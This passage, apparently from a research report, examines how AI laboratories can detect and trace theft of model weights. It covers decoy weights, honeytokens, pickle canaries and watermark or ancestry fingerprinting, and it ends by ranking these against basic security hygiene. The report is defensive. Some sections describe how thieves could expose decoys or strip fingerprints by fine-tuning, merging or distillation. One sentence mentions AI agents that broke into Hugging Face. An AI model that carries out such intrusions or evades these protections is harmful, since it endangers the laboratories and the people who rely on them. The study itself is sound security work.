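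Other checks are riskier because the thief has to read part of the file, either to see whether the numbers have the statistics of trained weights or to run a few layers of the model. If any read raises the alarm, these checks expose the thief, much as testing a false cloud key usually does. An intruder who controls the storage system might avoid the alarm by copying the whole disk, as the BRICKSTORM operators did when they cloned virtual machines.

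Backup programs and virus scanners read every file too, so defenders have to stop them from setting off the alarm. A list telling those programs to skip the decoys would identify every decoy to anyone who found it. It is safer to have the alarm ignore reads by the backup program's own account, although an intruder who takes over that account can then read the decoys unnoticed.

Decoys probably work better in an archive of old checkpoints than in the serving system. An archive may hold dozens of similar files that no machine is using, so an idle decoy looks normal there. With 10 decoys among 40 real checkpoints, a thief who copies three files at random takes at least one decoy about half the time (1 − C(40,3) ÷ C(50,3)). A thief who wants only the newest model will not choose at random, so the laboratory can give a decoy the name that people would expect for the next model.

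### What a convincing decoy costs

At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a 2-terabyte decoy would cost only $40 a month to store. Deciding what to put in the file is harder. Random numbers take up the right amount of space, but a thief who samples them may see that they do not come from a trained model. An openly released model has realistic statistics, but the thief can compare it with the public original. The laboratory could use one of its own older models, but the thief would then have a working model.

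A laboratory could instead use a scrambled copy of its real weights as bait, but this would be safe only if no thief could ever unscramble them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), tests a related defense that regularly rotates parts of a model's weights without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could recover useful weights from one layer with little effort, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

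The decoy would have to run to fool an intruder who watches the servers. If one chip holds 140 gigabytes and rents for $2 an hour, a 2-terabyte decoy needs at least 15 chips and costs about $21,600 for a 30-day month, or 540 times as much as storing it. Somebody would also have to send it believable requests.

A decoy could waste a thief's time even if the alarm failed. At 1 megabit a second, a 2-terabyte file takes about 185 days to copy. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that lasts T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With their figure of 0.1 percent a day, copying a decoy before the real file would reduce the thief's chance of success from 83 to 69 percent. If the daily chance of detection were 1 percent, the thief's chance of success would fall from 16 to 2 percent. But a careful thief would copy a sample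 first. A gigabyte takes just over two hours at that speed and may be enough to expose a poor decoy.

A working but inferior decoy model might persuade a thief to stop looking. The deception is unlikely to last if the laboratory sells access to the real model, because the thief can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. The nearest published work on misleading a thief may be *HoneypotNet*, which defends against people who copy a model by training another on its answers. It alters those answers so that the copy acquires a hidden flaw, but this does not help against someone who steals the weights themselves.

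### False credentials beside the weights

A thief usually needs a credential to open the storage system and, if the laboratory encrypts its weights, a key to decrypt them. The laboratory can leave a false storage credential in a plausible settings file, or register a false decryption key with its key service and raise an alarm when anyone asks to use it. These decoys require far fewer resources than a convincing 2-terabyte file, but they have the same weakness, because an intruder who controls a serving machine can see which credentials it uses.

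*PHANTOM* (2026) proposes making false credentials blend in by generating them in the style of a particular organization. It estimates that three kinds of scanner would flag 13 percent of these tokens, compared with 39.1 percent of tokens made from standard templates. The improvement is useful against automatic searches, but an intruder who has read a laboratory's files for months has much more information than a scanner for spotting a fake.

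### Why stolen weights cannot call home

A honeytoken document can alert its owner from the thief's computer because the program that opens it follows a link. Model weights are only numbers, which the software that runs the model multiplies by other numbers without contacting the laboratory.

The exception is a format such as pickle, which can run code when a program loads a file. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* proposes using this weakness for defense. The laboratory adds a few lines of code to a pickle file and places it in a private repository where authorized users are unlikely to open it. When somebody loads the file, the code looks up a unique internet hostname, which triggers an alert. The model still works normally, so the thief may notice nothing.

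As with a honeytoken document, the alert never arrives if the thief opens the file offline, an obvious precaution for a state group. The decoy also has to be in pickle format, whereas NVIDIA itself prefers safetensors, a format that contains no code to run. In a laboratory that has switched to safetensors, a pickle file would look out of place. Keeping pickle in everyday use so that the decoys blend in would expose the laboratory's staff to malicious files, a risk that seems to outweigh the benefit.

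NVIDIA gives no example of a thief falling for a decoy. No AI laboratory appears to have reported publicly that it uses decoy weights or has caught anyone with them. Tracebit states in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) that Anthropic uses honeypots in its security program, but Tracebit sells decoys, and a honeypot need not contain anything resembling a model. Because organizations tend to keep their decoys secret, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no laboratory uses decoy weights.

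### How an owner recognizes a stolen model

Model weights cannot send an alert when they are stolen, so the laboratory has to recognize them from what it can observe. Researchers call most methods of doing this "fingerprinting", whether the owner adds a mark or relies on traces that training leaves anyway.

| Method | What the laboratory needs | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained triggers | Replies to secret questions | Yes |
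| Statistical watermark | A large sample of the model's text | Yes |
| Mark in the parameters | The stolen weights | Yes, slightly |
| Ancestry test | The stolen weights, or replies from the model | No |

A laboratory using trained triggers teaches its model to answer certain secret questions in an unusual way. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two examples. One uses eight meaningless strings as questions and counts a model as marked if any of them produces a secret reply. The other uses 1,024 ordinary-looking questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany, and requires a minimum number of matches.

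A statistical watermark affects many of the model's word choices. A secret key divides the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into green and red, and the watermark makes green tokens more likely. The division changes as the text goes on. Normally the software that serves the model adds this preference, so a thief who takes only the weights gets a model without it. To mark the weights themselves, the laboratory trains the model to prefer green tokens in one kind of text, such as French.

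If a share γ of tokens is green, an unmarked model should produce about γL green tokens in a text of L tokens. When it produces G instead, the evidence for the watermark is:

z = (G − γL) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)L)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose 25 percent of tokens are green and the marked model chooses them 30 percent of the time. In 1,000 tokens, z is about 3.7. In 10,000 tokens it is about 11.5, so a laboratory that can collect enough text can detect even a slight preference.

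Stronger preferences are easier to detect but make the model worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent method of this kind. The marked model's accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64 to 61 percent, but the average score another language model gave its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73. French-speaking customers would get the worse writing as well as the thief, because a thief could steal any copy the laboratory left unmarked. The paper proposes favoring a green token only when its probability is already close to that of the model's most likely token. In the paper's tests, this preserved more of the writing quality at a given level of detectability.

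Brown and colleagues instead put the mark into the parameters. They encoded 128 bits, enough to record when and where the laboratory made the copy, and spread them across randomly chosen weights in one layer. They added extra bits so they could correct errors later. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. Reading the mark requires the stolen weights, so this method can identify a file posted online but not a model the thief offers only through a website.

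### Tests of shared ancestry

Ancestry tests need no mark, so they can also work on weights stolen before the laboratory marked them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares two sets of weights. Each of a model's internal units develops from its own random starting values during training. Further training changes the units but largely leaves them in the same order. The test therefore matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the same order.

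Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models. Their test worked even on a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the model's units, which does not change its answers. A second version lines up the units first. It worked despite shuffling, and even after whole layers were retrained from scratch, but it does not give an exact probability of a false match.

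*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the suspicious model's replies. The test measures how well that model predicts many of the owner's training examples and compares this with the order in which the owner's model was trained on them. Models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. If the owner shuffled the training data, there is no reason for an unrelated model to predict the later examples better.

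Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. In all but six cases, unrelated models would produce a result as strong by chance at most once in 100 million times. Three of the weakest results came from models that the further training had badly damaged. The test used between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of queries for each model, which a laboratory can afford but the service's operator might notice.

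The owner does not have to keep the ancestry test secret and only has to prepare by recording the training order. This is a strong argument for a laboratory to start with ancestry tests rather than marks. However, the evidence comes from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the test may not work as well on the largest models.

### The chance of a false match

Suppose a laboratory has trained 10 triggers into its model, and an unrelated model would give each secret reply 1 percent of the time. If chance matches are independent, the probability of five or more is the sum of C(10,k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k) for k from 5 to 10, or about 2 in 100 million. A laboratory that required five matches before making an accusation could test 100,000 unrelated models with about a 0.24 percent chance of wrongly accusing anyone.

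Accepting a single match out of eight would be too lenient with the same triggers, because an unrelated model would pass 7.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). That rule is reasonable only when an unrelated model would almost never produce the secret reply, for example because the reply is a long random string.

Chance matches may also not be independent. If someone publishes the triggers, other developers' models may learn all the replies from the internet. A laboratory that reveals its triggers in court to prove a theft may therefore be unable to rely on them again.

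### What survives changes to the model

Thieves may alter a model for ordinary reasons, without intending to remove a mark. They may fine-tune it, quantize it (store each number with fewer bits) or merge its weights with another model's.

Marks usually survive quantization. *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect recognition of its trained replies after the weights were reduced to 8 or 4 bits. The effect of fine-tuning is less predictable. Most marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived training on two other datasets. But *ImF* (2025) reports that matches for an older method, Chain & Hash, fell from 100 to 50 percent on one model after fine-tuning, and to 20 percent after fine-tuning combined with a deliberate attack.

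The effect of such losses depends on the number of triggers. The table assumes that an unrelated model matches each trigger 1 percent of the time and that triggers survive independently of one another.

| Chance that each trigger still works | At least 5 matches out of 10 | At least 10 matches out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | Over 99.99% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 99.8% |
| 1% (unrelated model) | 2 in 100 million | 8 in 100 million |

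With 100 triggers, the laboratory can still recognize a model that has lost 80 percent of them. But a single change can remove most of the triggers at once, a common-mode failure that the table leaves out. Merging seems to do this to some marks. In *KinGuard* (2026), merging rapidly erased two older kinds of trigger, while the developers' own mark remained close to 100 percent. *CTCC* (2025) reports that another mark, HashChain, stopped working even when the marked model made up 80 percent of the merged one.

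Parameter marks and ancestry tests also have gaps. Brown and colleagues recovered their full mark after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the 750 billion in Zhu and colleagues' hardest case, and did not test deliberate removal. Some older ancestry measures weaken after extensive fine-tuning, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), though the paper's own measure stayed close to its maximum.

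Distillation is the hardest case because the thief trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs and never reuses its weights. A mark in the old parameters does not carry over, and Zhu and colleagues' test is designed to classify the two models as unrelated. A statistical watermark might carry over, since the outputs contain it. Researchers have begun to include distilled models in their tests, as in *AttnDiff* (2026) and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). However, distillation requires extra computing, and the new model may be worse than the original.

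Most of these results come from people testing their own methods, which they tend to find more durable than rival ones. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*. They assumed a thief who offers the stolen model to the public, knows how the fingerprint works but not its secrets, and tries to hide it without making the model much less useful. They tested ten methods that rely on queries. For eight of them, including those from *FPEdit* and *ImF*, every secret query failed to identify the model. For the other two, 94 and 65 percent of queries failed. The abstract claims a complete bypass of all ten, which overstates the result for these two. The method with the 65 percent failure rate, a statistical watermark, might still work with enough queries. Even so, a laboratory should expect a capable thief who knows about its triggers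 to defeat them.

### Tracing a leak

Putting a different mark in each copy of the weights could show where a thief got them. Ten bits can number 1,000 servers, so the 128-bit mark also has room for a date. If the laboratory gave each server a newly marked copy at every weekly rebuild, investigators could tell from a leaked file which server it came from and in which week, even if their logs no longer went back that far.

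The mark identifies only the copy, so if 50 people could reach that copy, all 50 remain suspects, along with any intruder who had taken over one of their accounts. A thief who steals the master file before the laboratory adds the individual marks avoids them. A thief who steals two copies can compare them, and the differences may expose the marks.

Individual marks also complicate other defenses. They give every copy a different hash, so a laboratory that checks its weights against a single approved hash would have to keep a separate one for each server. Tracing is simpler for the few copies that a laboratory gives to outside partners.

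The best-known leak of this kind occurred in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He did not say whether the watermark identified the customer. Mensch also said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the link to Llama 2 with an ancestry test that used only the weights.

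In another case from 2024, which Nasery and colleagues describe, the developers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after outsiders used its replies to show that it was derived from someone else's. Both cases support using fingerprints against people who publish a model, but neither involved a state or a thief who wanted to stay hidden.

### Thieves who keep the model private

Every mark and ancestry test needs the thief's copy of the weights, its replies to questions or text it generated that the thief has published. Researchers are trying to make the published text enough. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes a watermark inside the weights that the owner could detect in published text without querying the thief's model. The method works only for models that send each token through a few of many specialized parts, and the owner still has to guess which texts to examine.

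Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to recognize text from unmarked models. One version of their test needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently strong results. Another could work with 320 tokens from very small models, but it required the owner to repeat the last part of training several times. This second version stopped working when the thief had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1 percent of the original amount of data.

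A state that steals a model may never publish anything the model writes. An intelligence agency could run it on an isolated network to analyze stolen documents or search for software flaws, and the laboratory would have no output to test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of attacker. It defines Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report, as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. If a laboratory searches for its mark and finds nothing, it learns very little about whether such an attacker has stolen its weights.

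## Whether AI laboratories should put these techniques before basic security

An AI laboratory has a limited number of security staff, so building decoy weights takes time away from work on patches, logins and logs. Specialists disagree about what should come first and what to emphasize, but they all think patching matters.

### The case for each order

Mandiant (2026) observes that attackers who use AI still depend on basic security gaps, and concludes that "mastering the fundamentals remains mission critical". RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for increasingly capable attackers. RAND similarly recommends, in general, getting mature versions of one level's measures working before investing in the next. The order can matter for decoys because their alerts are useless if nobody responds to them, and a honeypot on a network without an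 inventory adds another unmaintained machine.

Supporters of early deception reply that laboratories shouldn't wait to finish basic security, because that work never ends. CISA's 2026 guidance and Ferguson-Walter's review both recommend honeytokens as a cheap early warning. Wisseman (2026), in *GigaOm Radar for Deception Technology v5*, compares deception to a smoke detector, which stays silent until something is wrong. The argument is especially strong for model weights because, as SecurityWeek points out, a thief can copy them without altering the original file. SecurityWeek also reports that in 34 percent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider. If a state runs a stolen model on an isolated network, outsiders might never notice the theft.

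The SL5 Task Force comes closest to putting resiliency first. In its draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues plan for attacks on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Patching will not keep out such an attacker, so they want laboratories to start now on defenses that still work after a break-in. They state that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, and do not treat these defenses as a substitute for basic security.

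### How intrusions begin

The usual argument for basic security is that most intrusions use known flaws and stolen passwords. The latest figures only partly support this. Verizon (2026) found that 31 percent of breaches began when attackers exploited a software flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Stolen or misused credentials accounted for 13 percent (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). In Mandiant's investigations, exploits accounted for 32 percent, voice phishing (tricking people by telephone) for 11 percent, an earlier compromise by someone else for 10 percent, stolen credentials for 9 percent and email phishing for 6 percent. These shares cover only cases where investigators could identify how the attackers got in (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

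Exploits and credentials together began less than half of the breaches that Verizon and Mandiant studied, at 44 percent and 41 percent respectively. Credentials matter more later in an attack. Passwork, which sells a password manager, reports that Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 percent of breaches.

Many of the flaws were also exploited before they were "known holes". The three Mandiant saw exploited most often were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, and attackers were using all three before the vendors had released a complete fix. Prompt patching would have protected only the organizations that attackers had not yet reached.

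Even so, most organizations could do much better at patching. OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully and patched only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploits more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI. However, their data end in October 2025, before the newest AI models, which could leave defenders less time.

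These statistics may not apply well to state intruders. Ransomware played a part in 48 percent of the breaches Verizon counted, so criminals who will accept almost any victim strongly influence the totals. But an intruder who wants one particular laboratory's weights can try another route when the first fails.

Suppose a laboratory has five ways in, and each gives an attacker a 20 percent chance of success. A criminal tries one at random, then moves on to another company. Closing one of the five cuts the criminal's chance by a fifth, from 20 to 16 percent. A state group that tries all five has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵), and closing one cuts that by only about an eighth, to 59 percent. Basic security works against both, but a laboratory that estimates its benefit from general breach statistics will overestimate how much it protects against a state.

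### Midnight Blizzard

State groups do exploit basic security lapses. In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, a group that works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into Microsoft by password spraying. The guessed password belonged to an old account that had no multifactor login. The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that the company did not use for normal business (Microsoft, 2024).

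The intruders then used an old OAuth application to get from the test tenant to corporate email, according to Valence's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024). They read the mail of senior leaders and of employees in the cybersecurity and legal teams, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft discovered them on January 12, 2024, about six or seven weeks after they got in.

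Alex Stamos, an executive at the rival security company SentinelOne, said that two-factor login could have prevented the attack and that Microsoft "was not enforcing their own policies on certain systems" (IT Brew, *Microsoft’s latest compromise may have been easily avoidable*, 2024). He is probably right about the password spraying, but the same group was behind the SolarWinds attack, so it had other methods available if that had failed.

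The case also supports using deception early. Microsoft had the right policy and far more security staff than any AI laboratory, but it still missed an account. A false password in an executive's mailbox might have revealed the intruders sooner, if they had tried to use it. Expiry would have been more certain to help, because if the old application's permissions had lapsed when nobody renewed them, the intruders could not have used the test account to reach anything important.

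### What laboratories have disclosed

The publicly known security failures at AI laboratories are mostly basic. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained chat histories and secret keys. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an intruder had taken some users' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, its analytics supplier. Neither incident is known to have exposed model weights. OpenAI's most serious known lapse in 2026 was in monitoring and response, when it failed to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

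Leaks of model weights have come from people who already had them. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing the Mistral leak and the 2023 leak of a Meta language model. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's model reached the public through an employee of an early customer. Sending out fewer copies would have reduced the risk in both cases, but honeypots inside the companies would not have helped.

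Outsiders cannot tell how well laboratories protect weights today. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a member of the SL5 Task Force says that laboratories do not publicly state which RAND level they have reached, and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A laboratory that allows this does not meet SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

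In their own frameworks, the companies do not promise protection from a determined state. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's security levels and recommended higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. Both documents describe intentions and contain no test results.

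### Where RAND and the SL5 Task Force place the techniques

RAND does not include honeypots in its first two security levels, which consist mainly of ordinary good practice such as patching, hardware login keys and a response team on call at all hours. They first appear at SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can use. RAND calls honeypots controversial and says that "many experts believe them to be ineffective", but it does not give those experts' reasons. At SL4, which is meant to stop most state operations, it still asks for high-quality honeypots that staff monitor heavily.

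Those levels assume a large security staff. RAND suggests at least two dozen people at SL3, or 5 percent of the organization if that is more, and about 100 at SL4. A laboratory with five security employees could set up the same honeypots but would lack the staff needed to make them useful.

RAND also introduces non-persistence at SL3, where nobody has permanent access and people must periodically renew their permissions. At that level, it asks for frequent comparisons between running software and a protected "gold image", but does not list scheduled rebuilds. The comparisons reveal altered files but do not remove an intruder they miss.

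RAND emphasizes independence between defenses more than variety for its own sake. SL3 requires two security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, so two firewalls with the same flaw would not count as two layers. At SL5, RAND also restricts software and hardware to what the laboratory develops itself or buys from an extremely reliable source, which limits how many suppliers it can use.

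Thiergart and colleagues require every network link between facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. As with the nested VPNs, an attacker has to break both. They also ask laboratories to diversify suppliers of critical components where feasible.

The draft does not require decoys or scheduled rebuilds, but this is weak evidence that its writers reject them, because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. An engineer can plant a honeytoken in an afternoon. The draft's main protection against theft is a physical limit on how much data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights. The limit works even when nobody detects the thief.

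RAND allows a laboratory that must reach several security levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures of a higher level while it finishes the lower ones. This applies to redesigning data centers, but it is not a reason to build a decoy network early.

### What the techniques cost

Published costs are too scarce for a precise comparison, so the entries for cost and staff below are rough judgments.

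| Technique | Cost | Staff | Hygiene it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring credentials | Moderate | A team to run the access service | A list of accounts, strong logins | Real thefts that expiry would have limited |
| Automated rebuilds | High at first, then moderate | Engineers to maintain images | Inventory, patched images | Laboratory tests, no comparison of real networks |
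| Honeytokens | Low | Someone to answer alarms at any hour | Reliable logs | Some real catches, success against states unknown |
| Honeypots | Low to high | Regular upkeep | Segmentation | One large experiment with professionals |
| Decoy weights | Low to store, high to run | A few specialists | Few copies, logged access | No public report of a catch |
| Marks and ancestry tests | Low to moderate | A few researchers | None, but they do not prevent theft | Good for published models, poor for hidden ones |
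| Two different products in series | Moderate | Experts in both | Prompt patches for both | Good data on shared flaws, little on thefts prevented |
| Changing network addresses | High | Network specialists | Segmentation | Small tests, weak against skilled attackers |

Besides the work of isolating a decoy, an organization may need legal advice before deploying it, according to NIST's control for decoys, which Open Security Architecture reproduces in *SC-26 Decoys*.

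NIST classes expiring credentials and automated rebuilds as non-persistence, but they also belong with basic hygiene, so a laboratory that invests in them does not have to choose between the two. A permission that expires automatically ends even if staff forget to review access. A server that an organization rebuilds every week from a current image also receives patches within about a week of their reaching the image, compared with Verizon's median of 43 days. Both techniques also expose gaps in the inventory, because nobody can rebuild a server or renew an account that is missing from it.

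Mixing products has the opposite effect, because each one adds to the work of basic security. An organization that takes 43 days to patch one firewall will probably take at least as long to patch two different ones.

### A hypothetical budget

Suppose a laboratory faces a 10 percent chance that an intruder will break in and steal its weights this year. It has $20,000 to spend on either another round of patching or a few dozen honeytokens. These figures are invented.

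Let *a* be the share of thefts that the patching would prevent by keeping the intruder out. Let *d* be the chance that an intruder uses a honeytoken before reaching the weights, and *r* the chance that staff then respond in time to stop the theft. The honeytokens prevent a share *d* × *r* of thefts, so they are the better purchase when:

*d* × *r* > *a*

The overall risk of theft does not affect this comparison. The table's first row assumes a well-patched laboratory where another round of patching would prevent 5 percent of thefts, intruders use a token 30 percent of the time, and staff respond in time to half the alarms. Each later row changes one of those assumptions.

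| Situation | Chance of theft after patching | Chance of theft with honeytokens |
|---|---|---|
| Well patched, staff answer alarms | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| A known hole in the VPN gateway causes half the risk | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Staff respond in time to only 10% of alarms | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| A careful intruder uses a token only 5% of the time | 9.5% | 9.75% |

Honeytokens are the better choice only in the first row of the table. The case for patching is clearest for the open gateway, and it is stronger than the table shows, because catching one intruder with a honeytoken leaves the gateway open to the next.

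The result changes if the tokens cost much less than the patching. At $2,000, the tokens reduce the risk in the last row by a quarter of a percentage point, compared with half a point for $20,000 of patching. That is five times as much protection per dollar, even against an intruder who avoids nearly all the tokens. The laboratory could then buy the tokens and spend the other $18,000 on patches. This is the best argument for using deception early, but it applies to a handful of honeytokens, not to a replica network that needs its own staff.

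### The order the evidence supports

A laboratory should first close the gaps that give an intruder easy access to its network or the weights. It should patch devices at the edge of the network within days, require hardware keys for logins, delete forgotten accounts and move weights off laptops. It should also introduce expiring credentials at this stage.

A laboratory can add honeytokens as soon as somebody is on call to respond to their alerts, well before its basic security is complete. A few fake keys on important servers are enough to start with. A test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday will show whether anyone responds and whether the laboratory is ready for more.

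Automated rebuilds and limits on outgoing data come next, though a laboratory that expects to face a top state should start designing the limits at once because they may require new hardware. A laboratory can add a second supplier where an attacker would have to break both products, such as at the outgoing gateway. Realistic honeypots, decoy weights and individually marked copies can wait until there are enough people to maintain them. Changing network addresses is the lowest priority. Ancestry tests are an exception to this ranking, because recording the training order costs almost nothing and has to be done while the model is being trained.

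The evidence is much better for the first measures in this order than for the last. If skilled red teams with valid logins regularly set off honeytokens in tests at working laboratories, decoys would deserve more money sooner. If they rarely did, a laboratory should buy only a few tokens. Isolation and rebuilds should move up if attackers using AI can routinely exploit flaws before any patch exists, because another round of patching would then prevent fewer thefts.

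The order also depends on what the laboratory most wants to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the theft of research methods. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A limit on outgoing data that stops a 2-terabyte model would let a two-page description through. False documents and narrow access may therefore deserve earlier attention for research methods than for model weights.
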